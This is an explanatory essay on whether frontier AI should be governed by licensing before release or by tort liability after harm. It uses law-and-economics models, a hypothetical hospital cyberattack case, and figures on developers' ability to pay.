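# Licensing before release or liability after harm: the choice in proposals for governing frontier AI

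## What do licensing and liability each do, and when do they act?

Governments have two main ways of controlling a dangerous activity. They can forbid it until an official approves, as most countries do with nuclear power stations and new medicines. Or they can allow it and make anyone who causes harm pay afterwards, as when a crane drops its load on a passer-by. Lawyers call control before the event ex ante and control after it ex post. Each approach has advocates who want to apply it to the most capable AI models. OpenAI openly argued for licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of American and foreign rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Legal scholars have written at length about the rules courts should use to make AI developers pay for harm.

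A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides whether to release it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) contrasts general-purpose models with narrow ones, which might steer a car or diagnose a disease but not both. A frontier model can write, program, answer customers and carry out plans on a computer, so nobody can list all its uses in advance.

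Statutes need a more precise threshold than "near the highest level", and most set it by the number of computing operations used in training. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and lets the European AI Office designate individual smaller models. Size is only a proxy for danger, and when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, one of his objections was that small specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

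### Permission and payment

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2003) gives the example of a restaurant that may not open before it passes a safety inspection. Some licences go to a person or company and cover whatever the holder does within certain limits, as a driving licence does. Approval regulation is narrower and more demanding, because the authority decides on each product separately, using evidence the maker must supply. For AI, that would mean a new decision on each model, and probably a dispute each time about how much a model can change before it counts as a new one.

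Pre-deployment testing, which examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, is not the same as licensing. Depending on the rules around the test, an authority may be able to block release after a bad result or may only learn of the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider framework for this pre-release access, which CSIS describes as voluntary.

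Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A court decides whether the duty exists, usually under tort law, the body of rules on remedies for wrongful injury. In the United States this is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. Its ordinary form is negligence, which makes a defendant pay only if it took less than reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a claimant must ordinarily prove:

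- duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty, typically one of reasonable care;
- breach: the defendant fell short of it;
- causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury;
- damage: the claimant suffered an injury of a sort the law recognises.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the law keeps this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In a negligence case, the court has to determine how much care the defendant should have taken and how much it took. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. The difference is large for a frontier model, because assessing care could involve examining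 months of decisions about training data, tests and safeguards.

Product liability is the best-known form of strict liability, although parts of it depend on fault. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, so in Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is for now the only tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers. Even if courts ruled that models are products, product liability would not cover harm from a model that a company uses only internally or that thieves copy from its servers, because the company has not sold anything in either case.

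### One release under each system

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, has just finished training a model called Heron, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Larkspur's testers have noticed this and written a memo. Six weeks after Larkspur releases Heron, an intruder uses it to break into a hospital group's computers. The hospitals cancel operations for four days, and a patient who needed urgent surgery dies.

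Under approval regulation, Larkspur has to apply to the regulator and submit its test results long before there is any intruder. Larkspur would hold those results under any system, but here it can't get permission without handing them over. It also bears the burden of proof, so doubt counts against release, though how much doubt depends on the standard in the statute. The regulator reads the file without anyone having to complain, even if the hospital group has never heard of Heron. If the regulator is unconvinced, it can refuse permission or attach conditions, such as allowing only vetted security firms to use Heron for the first few months. The licence itself offers no compensation, so if the regulator approves Heron by mistake, the patient's family has to seek compensation some other way.

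In a system of liability alone, Larkspur weighs the risks, perhaps including a lawsuit, and releases Heron without needing anyone's consent. Legal action can begin only after the break-in, if the hospital group or the family sues. They may never learn that the intruder used Heron, or they may decide that a case would cost more than it could bring. Either way, there is no case, because a tort claim starts only when an injured party brings it.

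If injured people do sue, duty is probably the easiest of the four elements of negligence to prove. A company, including a frontier developer, owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it, as an article in the legal publication Lawfare explains.

Breach is harder to prove because the evidence is in Larkspur's files. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to check their claims or establish liability. The family's lawyers can ask the court to make Larkspur hand over documents, and the testers' memo would change the case. Ramakrishnan expects that claimants will probably find enough evidence to reach a jury where a model itself has behaved egregiously. Heron's case is less favourable, since the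 model did roughly what its user wanted. Searching for evidence also costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers what claimants can expect from a settlement and may put them off suing at all.

To prove causation, the family must show that the intruder would have failed without Larkspur's carelessness. Larkspur will argue that another model or a persistent human would have found the same security hole, and that a criminal's choice came between the release and the death. The claimants must also show damage that the law recognises. A death plainly qualifies, but the hospital group's lost income may be pure economic loss, which courts have been less willing to compensate.

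A claimant who wins a liability suit receives compensatory damages, which aim to make the claimant whole, sometimes a further sum for pain and suffering, and in exceptional cases punitive damages. Until then, the injured bear the loss themselves. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) contrast this with rules that apply before harm occurs. Developers initially pay to comply with those rules and typically pass the expense on to their customers, whereas losses from harm fall first on victims, including people who cannot afford a lawyer.

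### When control acts, and who starts it

Licensing and liability differ in when the law acts and in who starts the legal process, the state or the injured party. Choosing between regulation and the courts does not determine when the law acts, because a private party can go to court before any harm occurs and the state can impose a fine afterward.

Shavell distinguishes three points at which the law can act. It can prevent an act. It can punish the act whether or not it causes harm, as when someone shoots at another person and misses. Or it can wait until harm occurs. With a model release, an authority could block the release, penalise a careless release that has not yet hurt anyone, or act only after the model causes harm, such as the failure of a hospital's computers. The usual terms, ex ante and ex post, obscure the second option. A fine for skipping a required test is ex post because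 it follows the breach, but it can come well before any injury.

Shavell thinks that who should start the process depends mostly on who naturally has the information. People hit by a car or a falling load generally know who did it, or can easily find out. Letting them sue and keep the damages brings that knowledge to the courts at little public expense. Other dangers take expertise or access to detect. Members of the public cannot ordinarily walk into a nuclear plant, a drug factory or a restaurant's kitchen, so public inspectors have to do it for them. Frontier AI looks more like these dangers. The hospital group knows that something has gone badly wrong, but it cannot see Heron's test results and may not know that Heron was involved.

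Liability can also change what happens before release, as licensing can. Curl and Rozenshtein describe tort liability as acting both before and after harm, because a company pays after the harm but the threat of paying gives it a reason to prevent harm now. Larkspur might have held Heron back for fear of this lawsuit. Under licensing, an official decides whether the model is released, while under liability the developer decides, and a court reviews that decision only if something goes wrong and somebody sues.

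### Between the poles

Most of what legislatures have enacted for frontier models neither requires a licence nor creates a new right to sue. The table groups the main instruments by when they act and who initiates them.

| Instrument | When it acts | Who starts it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, approval regulation | Before release | State | Forbids release without permission |
| Registration | Usually before release | State | Puts developers or models on an official list |
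| Disclosure | Before release and after incidents | State | Makes developers publish or report information |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Usually before release | State | Produces evidence, leaves the decision with the developer |
| Fine for breach of a safety duty | After the breach, with or without harm | State | Makes the breach expensive |
| Injunction | Usually before the threatened harm | Private party | Orders the defendant to stop |
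| Tort liability | After harm | Injured party | Compensates the injured party |

Registration is the lightest of these measures. It tells the state who is building what, without requiring developers to get approval. Disclosure goes further. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the most severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Neither duty stops a release, but both create records that a regulator or a claimant's lawyer could use later.

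Mandatory testing without a government veto over release is the instrument closest to licensing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, but the evaluation can be internal and developers don't have to wait for an official's consent. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York removed similar clauses from their bills before finalizing them, in New York after fierce opposition.

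Fines for breach give such duties some force, and both the California and the New York statutes carry civil penalties. The fines can be much smaller than the possible harm. In Shavell's example, a firm that could save $1,000 by doing without fire extinguishers will install them if it is certain to be fined slightly more than that, whether or not a fire occurs. But the state has to know which precautions are worth requiring, which is fairly easy with fire extinguishers and much harder with a new kind of AI model.

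An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. It lets courts act before harm occurs, because a private party can ask for one while the harm is still only a threat. For example, a neighbour might seek an injunction over a badly maintained pool of toxic waste. People tend to seek injunctions against dangers they can recognise for themselves, such as vicious dogs or noxious smells, and a judge can often rely on a record of past trouble. The hospital group would have had neither advantage against Heron. Before the release, it would have had to know what Larkspur's testers knew and then persuade a judge that the danger was real.

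A government can use both licensing and liability. A restaurant, for example, has to pass inspection, and its customers can still sue if they are hurt in a fire there.

### Three tests

The choice between licensing and liability for frontier AI depends on facts about the harm and the developer. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four considerations for accidents in general: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier models, three tests cover most of the dispute.

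Liability depends on whether the harm can be seen and proved. The case against Larkspur never begins if nobody connects the break-in to Heron, and it fails if the family cannot prove carelessness.

A developer that could not pay in full the damages a court might award is judgment-proof. Shavell explains that such a developer has too little incentive to reduce risk, because part of the loss will fall on somebody else whatever the court decides.

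Money can repair a hospital's computers but not bring back a patient who died. Curl and Rozenshtein hold that prevention is worth more where harm is hard or impossible to reverse. They add that prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and that a rule based on such predictions may be too broad for a technology with so many uses.

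## When does economic theory favour prior approval over liability?

Economists who compare prior approval with liability mostly want to know which one gets companies to take sensible precautions at the lowest total cost, and treat compensating victims as secondary. In *Regulation (Agencies) Versus Litigation (Courts)*, the American judge Posner (2009) treats injury lawsuits as a kind of regulation by judges. He values them because the threat of paying damages deters carelessness, and leaves compensation mainly to insurance. By this standard, a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average, so a company can take too much care as well as too little.

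### Monitoring inputs or monitoring outcomes

In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), an early comparison of the two approaches, the economist Donald Wittman described the choice as one between monitoring inputs, meaning the conduct that makes harm more or less likely, and monitoring outcomes, meaning the harm itself. Police monitor an input when they enforce a speed limit, while a court monitors an outcome when it hears a claim over a broken leg. In Wittman's account, the choice depends largely on which is cheaper to monitor.

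How well the input predicts the outcome also matters. A radar gun measures speed cheaply, but as Posner points out, a speed limit doesn't adjust for traffic, weather, the time of day or the driver's skill, so it also stops some people from driving fast when it would be safe. A court deciding whether a driver was negligent can consider all of these, but the proceeding is much more expensive than issuing a speeding ticket, and its result is less predictable.

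Governments control new drugs mainly by prior approval and medical treatment mainly through malpractice suits. Posner thinks two differences help explain why. An agency can test a drug once before it is sold to millions of people, but it could not approve every procedure that every doctor performs. An unsafe drug that the agency missed could also do enormous damage, while a botched procedure injures one patient. A frontier model is like a drug in that one release reaches a great many people. But those people use it in very different ways, and a regulator could not review every use, just as it could not review every medical procedure.

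For AI developers, the inputs include the amount of computing used in training, the tests they run before release and the security of their servers. Computing is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Test results are more closely related to danger but take expertise to interpret. Outcomes are a poor guide to how careful a developer was, because disasters are rare. If carelessness raises the chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 2%, 98 out of 100 careless developers will still have a clean record. Liability can still deter carelessness if the payment is large enough to make up for its rarity, so its effect depends heavily on how much a developer can afford to pay.

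### Shavell's four factors

Wittman's comparison concerns the cost of information. Shavell's four factors also include whether the injurer can pay and whether anyone will sue.

Liability usually has the advantage when the people creating a risk know more about it than a regulator does, as they usually do. Someone cutting down a tree in a back garden knows far more than an official about the chance that it will hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let that person choose the precautions and pay for any damage. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* reports a similar argument by the law professor Kyle Logue that liability makes better use of what firms know about preventing harm. But some dangers are obvious to everybody, such as driving fast past a school, and others take medical or ecological expertise to assess. In those cases a public authority may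 know as much as the people it regulates, or more, and loses little by telling them what to do.

Courts also have the advantage of hindsight. Under strict liability, a court need only measure the harm that happened, whereas a regulator must estimate harm that may never happen and the cost of preventing it. According to *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, earlier writers mostly preferred control after the event for this reason. The article accepts that later information is useful when the regulated parties differ from one another, but argues that the social cost of waiting for it can be prohibitive, especially when limited-liability companies cause the harm.

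Judging after the harm is also less of an advantage under negligence, because the court must decide which precautions were worth their cost, much as a regulator does. In a later survey, Shavell therefore groups negligence with regulation as methods that perform badly when the state is poorly informed. This limitation matters for AI because, on Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to developers today.

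Economic theory favours regulation when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, because the threat of damages is then too weak to make it careful. A hotel owner, for example, may be able to afford sprinklers but not the damages for a fatal fire. Shavell analysed such "judgment-proof" injurers more fully in 1986.

The chance that those who cause harm will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. A patient with lung cancer may be unable to tell whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or nothing man-made. In other cases the harm takes decades to appear, or is spread across so many people that none has enough reason to sue. An inspector can check a factory's air filters without first solving these problems.

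Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone, including those who would never have caused harm. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the extreme case in which proper care removes the danger entirely. If the threat of liability brings about that care, no one ever sues and the system costs nothing to administer, while inspections would still cost money. In some cases, though, regulation costs less. An official can check the height of a factory chimney cheaply, and random checks may be enough to make most firms comply. Lawsuits cost more when pollution continuously harms millions of people, each of whom has a separate loss to prove.

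Shavell tentatively suggests that existing law roughly follows these factors. Everyday accidents, such as the tree and the garage, mostly go to the courts. Explosives, dams and toxic chemicals are heavily regulated, because the harm can be hard to trace or exceed what the owner could pay. Shavell does not claim that legislators worked this out deliberately, and mentions interest-group pressure as another influence.

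### The formal model

The factors often conflict. A company may understand its own risks better than any official but be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell analysed such conflicts with a formal model that includes knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, but not administrative cost.

In the formal model, each firm spends an amount x on care. The probability that it causes an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If there is an accident, it does harm h, and h differs from firm to firm. Society wants the smallest possible total of spending on care and expected harm:

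x + p(x)h

At the best level of care, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm, so firms capable of greater harm should spend more.

Under liability, each firm knows its own h but does not expect to pay all of it. Let q be the chance that somebody sues after an accident, and y the firm's assets. A firm that loses in court pays either the full harm or everything it has, whichever is smaller, which is written min(h, y). The firm therefore minimises

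x + q p(x) min(h, y)

This is society's calculation with a smaller number in place of h. A firm that could cause $50 billion of harm, but owns $20 billion and faces a 50% chance of a lawsuit, will be only as careful as a fully liable firm that could cause $10 billion of harm. Firms that could cause more harm still take more care under liability, but only up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

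The regulator knows how potential harm, h, varies across the industry but not how much harm each firm could cause, so it has to set one standard that every firm must meet before it can operate. Its best option is to require the level of care that would suit a firm with average h. Firms that pose less danger than average then spend too much on care, and those that pose more spend too little.

Neither regulation nor liability is always better. Regulation does better if q or y is low enough, because firms facing liability then ignore most of the harm they could do. It also does better if firms are so alike that one standard suits nearly all of them, provided that firms under liability expect to pay for even slightly less than the full harm they cause. Otherwise, liability does better because each firm adjusts its care to the danger it poses, which only it can observe.

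### An example with AI developers

Suppose that safeguards cost an AI developer $400 million and cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose also that a disaster at half of developers would cause $50 billion of harm, and a disaster at the other half would cause $10 billion.

The safeguards reduce the chance of a disaster by 1.5 percentage points. For a developer that could cause $50 billion of harm, they prevent $750 million of expected harm, a net gain of $350 million. For one that could cause $10 billion, they prevent only $150 million, a net loss of $250 million. Ideally, then, only the more dangerous half of developers would buy the safeguards.

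| Arrangement | Developers that could cause $50bn of harm | Developers that could cause $10bn of harm | Average gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect liability | Buy safeguards: gain $350m | Do not buy: $0 | $175m |
| Rule requiring safeguards of all | Buy: gain $350m | Buy: lose $250m | $50m |
| Liability, assets of only $15bn | Do not buy: $0 | Do not buy: $0 | $0 |

Under perfect liability, somebody is certain to sue and the developer can pay in full. This produces the ideal result without any official knowing which developers are dangerous. But if developers have only $15 billion in assets, even the more dangerous ones save just $225 million in expected damages (1.5% of $15 billion) by buying safeguards, so they don't spend the $400 million that the safeguards cost. A developer would have to expect to pay at least $26.7 billion after a disaster for the purchase to be worthwhile.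 A low chance of a lawsuit can have the same effect. A developer that could pay the whole $50 billion, but saw only an even chance that anyone would sue, would save $375 million by buying the safeguards, so it would not buy them either.

The rule works on the same developers because they can easily afford $400 million. If detection were certain, a fine slightly above the cost of complying would be enough, as with Shavell's fire extinguishers. Posner argues more generally that prior rules can rely on light penalties, since the right penalty for creating a risk is normally smaller than the right one for causing an injury.

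But the rule is worth having only if enough developers are dangerous, which in this example means more than about 42% of them. If only a quarter could cause $50 billion of harm, making every developer buy safeguards would lose an average of $100 million per developer, so the regulator should require nothing.

Approval regulation might avoid this waste. Shavell's regulator sets a uniform standard because it cannot observe each firm's h, but reviewing AI models one at a time is meant to reveal something about h. A regulator that could perfectly distinguish the two kinds of developer would gain the full $175 million, $125 million more than the blanket rule, before counting the cost of the reviews. An imperfect regulator that was equally reliable for both kinds of developer would still beat the blanket rule if it was right more than about 58% of the time.

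### Using both

Shavell finds that when liability is imperfect but not too weak, the best policy is to set a standard and also make firms liable. The more dangerous firms then go beyond the standard because they fear lawsuits, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability and avoid overburdening the safer firms. The standard binds only the least dangerous firms and keeps them from neglecting care altogether.

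Shavell illustrates this with small accidents. Firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with each $1,000 step in that range equally common, and the probability of an accident falls exponentially as spending on care rises. If regulation is the only instrument, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens as liability gets weaker.

| Firm's assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard if used with liability | Firms that the standard affects |
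|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

If firms have assets of $60,000 and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, liability would lead even the most dangerous firm to spend only about $80 on care, so it adds nothing to the standard. The same is true for the hypothetical AI developers with $15 billion. If lawsuits are certain and every firm can pay in full, the best standard is zero. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) made a similar case for using regulation and liability together, but based it on firms' uncertainty about how much care a court will expect.

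Shavell then assumes that the regulator knows something the firms do not. Each firm still has private knowledge of the harm that depends on its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows the part that is the same for all firms, perhaps because the evidence is too technical to explain to them. In the numerical version, this common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and firms act on the average, $10,000. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $81 when the common part is $20,000, because firms then underestimate the danger. The best standard falls to $70 when the common part is $10,000, as firms assume, and to zero when the common part is $0, because firms already take more than enough care.

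### What the model leaves out

In Shavell's model, the regulator lacks information only about individual firms. It knows the range of possible harm, the cost of care and exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk. An AI regulator might be wrong about any of these. Suppose the $400 million safeguards actually cut the chance of a disaster only from 2% to 1.5%. Requiring them would then cause an average net loss of $250 million per developer. Under liability, developers who knew how little the safeguards achieved would not adopt them.

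A regulator can also serve the wrong interests. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer, 2010) describes George Stigler's theory that industries capture their regulators and use them to raise prices or keep out competitors. An expensive licence for AI developers could do that if established companies could afford it and newcomers could not. Posner considers agencies much more exposed to interest-group pressure than courts, partly because politicians appoint agency heads and congressional committees oversee their work. But Shleifer doubts that politics fully explains regulation, because it is extensive in all the richest and most democratic countries, where people seem to accept it.

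Shleifer bases the efficiency case for regulation on the failures of courts. In the formal model, a court that hears a case always identifies the right defendant and measures the harm exactly. Real judges have to reconstruct events they did not see, choose between conflicting precedents and rely on experts paid by the parties. A careless company may skip precautions in the hope of confusing the judge, while a careful one may have to pay for harm it did not cause. Shleifer also says that regulators often have deeper problems than courts. The choice is therefore between two flawed institutions, and the formal model leaves out many of the flaws in both.

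The formula also omits the benefit of the activity, and in it every firm operates and chooses only how careful to be. If courts sometimes impose huge damages by mistake, companies may leave the industry or never enter it, and Shleifer counts that as a loss because the business may have been useful. Delays in approval can also discourage innovation. In the AI example, a delay that cost each developer $60 million would more than cancel the $50 million gain from the rule.

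Whether to release an AI model at all is what Shavell calls a choice of activity level, and strict liability guides this choice better than negligence does. A developer that has bought the safeguards still has a 0.5% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an expected loss of $250 million. If it is strictly liable and can pay, it will release the model only if it expects to earn more than that. Under negligence it owes nothing once it has taken reasonable care, so it may release a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Ordinary safety regulation usually doesn't prevent such releases either, because it prescribes precautions without limiting the activity. A licensing authority could prevent them by refusing permission, but it would need to estimate the model's benefits as well as its risks.

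Finally, all the harm in the formal model falls on other people. A real disaster could also drive away the developer's customers or kill its own staff, so the developer has a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. But if a disaster would destroy the $15 billion company anyway, the threat of damages adds nothing, since the company can lose its $15 billion only once. The safeguards would be worth buying only if the people who run the company had something else at stake, such as their own safety, that they valued at another $11.7 billion.

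### How frontier AI scores on knowledge and cost

On one reading, developers know more than the government because they trained the model, know which safeguards they tried and abandoned, and hold the test results, as Larkspur did with Heron. This favours liability if developers can pay damages and somebody will sue.

On the other reading, developers lack some of the information needed to judge the danger. How much damage an AI model does depends partly on who is trying to misuse it and how well hospitals or power grids can withstand an attack. Intelligence agencies may know a good deal about both but be unable to share it. A public body that tests several companies' AI models can also notice a danger common to all of them, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might through its agreements with five developers. Shavell's extended model fits this situation and favours a prior standard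 if the government knows that the danger is greater than developers believe. There is less need for a standard if the government knows that the danger is smaller.

Both readings can be right about different harms. Developers probably know more about faulty code or bad advice to customers, while governments may know more about weapons and attacks on infrastructure. An approval authority can obtain developers' test results, but it can't as easily obtain the experience needed to interpret them. Neither side may know much about a new ability that surprised its developers. Liability then loses its usual advantage without the regulator gaining one, so the knowledge factor gives little guidance.

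Administrative cost favours liability, though only slightly for major releases. If reviewing an AI model costs $5 million, litigation after a disaster costs $200 million, and the chance of a disaster is between 0.5% and 2%, the expected cost of litigation is $1 million to $4 million per model. Liability is cheaper, but the saving is small beside the $50 million that each developer gains on average from the safeguards rule. Few companies build frontier models, so the total cost of reviews would be modest too. It would rise if the law treated every update as a new model, because the regulator would have to pay for a review even when the update had not made the model more dangerous.

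## Could an AI developer pay for a catastrophe it caused?

A judgment-proof company takes too little care, as the formal model showed. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that it is also too willing to take up the dangerous activity. In his example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility could lose only its $100 million.

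A company with too few assets to cover the harm it might cause cuts back on care less under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, taking reasonable care removes the duty to pay, while under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely. So within some range of assets below the possible harm, a company takes proper care under negligence but not under strict liability.

The AI developer in the earlier example could cause a disaster that does $50 billion of harm. Spending $400 million on safeguards would cut the chance of that disaster from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose the developer has $22 billion of assets, and victims are certain to sue and prove their case.

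| Rule | Expected payment without safeguards | Expected payment with safeguards | Saving | Buys safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $440m | $0 | $440m | Yes |
| Strict liability | $440m | $110m | $330m | No |

Under negligence, any developer with more than $20 billion buys the safeguards. Under strict liability, a developer needs $26.7 billion before it buys them. Negligence can easily lose this advantage, because victims must prove carelessness. If the chance that they sue and prove it falls to 90%, the saving for the developer with $22 billion drops to $396 million, and it doesn't buy the safeguards under negligence either.

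The liability rule also affects whether the developer releases the model. Under strict liability, the developer skips the safeguards and releases the model if it expects to earn more than $440 million, although the expected harm is $1 billion. Under negligence, it pays for the safeguards and releases the model if it expects to earn more than their $400 million cost. The full cost to society is then $650 million, including the remaining risk, so the developer may still release a model that isn't worth its cost to society, but the gap between the developer's cost and society's is smaller.

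### What developers could pay in 2026

California's S.B. 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP far more than that, about $65 billion. Lloyd's of London estimated in 2023 that a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, which gives some idea of what a pandemic started with an AI model's help might cost.

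Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an available credit line, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Harm | Rough cost | Compared with Anthropic's $146.6bn |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53's threshold for property damage | $1bn | Less than 1% |
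| Deepwater Horizon | $65bn | 44% |
| Attack on a payments system | $3.5tn | 24 times |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16tn | 109 times |

The larger figures overstate what a court would award, because they include kinds of lost income that courts rarely compensate. Even so, no developer could come close to paying for a pandemic. The richest developers could now pay for a disaster in the tens of billions of dollars, contrary to the old assumption that AI developers could not. Anthropic has several times the $26.7 billion at which strict liability works in the example.

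Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Victims could not count on collecting a sum like that, because the amount available would depend on what the company was worth after the disaster. If investors still expected large profits, Anthropic could sell new shares to pay a judgment bigger than its cash. If customers left, or a government ordered it to withdraw its models, the company would lose much of its value just as the claims arrived.

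Anthropic's reported losses are a poor measure of its ability to pay. Its net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, and its operating loss was only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the same explanation for a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year, and notes that cash flow in that period was positive. The company's commitments to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, matter more. They equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

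OpenAI is in a weaker position to pay. Its revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts its operating loss at more than $10.9 billion. It was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in, and investors might stop covering the difference after a disaster. Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. A developer just large enough for S.B. 53's main duties, with $500 million of annual revenue, might not survive a $1 billion judgment.

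### Limited liability, bankruptcy and subsidiaries

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose the value of their shares but not, as a rule, their other property. This makes it easier to raise money for risky ventures, but it also means that once a developer's own money runs out, victims cannot collect the rest of what they are owed from its investors.

When a company can't pay its debts, a bankruptcy court divides what is left. It pays lenders with collateral first, and accident victims normally share the remainder with other unsecured creditors, such as suppliers whose contracts the company has broken. Suppose a developer has $200 billion left after paying its secured lenders, and owes $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers. Each group gets 50 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive only $50 billion, even though the company had twice what it owed them.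 Anthropic's spending commitments could therefore reduce what victims recover, although suppliers that can resell the computing elsewhere would have smaller claims.

A company can also put its dangerous work in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If Larkspur had released Heron through a subsidiary with $1 billion, the hospitals and the patient's family could ordinarily collect only from that subsidiary, unless they showed that Larkspur itself had been careless. Courts sometimes hold the owner liable anyway (called "piercing the corporate veil"), but mostly when the owner has abused the arrangement, for example by mixing the two companies' money. Using a subsidiary to limit liability doesn't always work. Courts rejected all three of Johnson & Johnson's attempts to resolve claims over its talcum powder through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, the last in 2025.

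Shavell lists wider liability for owners as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem. This remedy helps to the extent that the owner has its own money at stake and can control the subsidiary. Both are likely when a large technology company owns an AI laboratory.

### Requiring assets or insurance

Another remedy is to let only companies with a minimum level of assets take part. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this keeps out the firms with the least to lose, which would take the least care and have the least reason to stay out on their own. But it also keeps out some firms whose activity is worth the risk. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of harm but cause only about $100,000 on average. A $2 million minimum would exclude operators who could easily pay the $100,000.

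Shavell therefore finds that the best minimum is lower than the full harm. In the AI example, a minimum of $20 billion is enough under negligence, although the disaster would cost $50 billion. Even this lower minimum would shut out nearly every new company. It also wouldn't change the behaviour of firms that already meet it. A regulator would have to make sure that a developer didn't promise the same money to its suppliers.

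Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the risk in advance, through its premiums. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, much closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. Insurance also increases the reward for taking care, if the insurer can observe that care and adjusts the premium. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to the uninsured person and $500 to the insured one.

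Suppose the law makes the AI developer strictly liable and requires it to buy $50 billion of insurance. A fair premium is $1 billion without the safeguards and $250 million with them, so spending $400 million on the safeguards cuts the premium by $750 million. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguards are in place, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer doesn't buy them. The insurance requirement can then do harm, because an uninsured developer with $30 billion would have bought the safeguards to protect its own money, and full insurance removes that reason.

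Few developers would buy so much insurance unless the law required it. For the company with $22 billion, 56% of the premium on a $50 billion policy would cover losses it would never have to pay.

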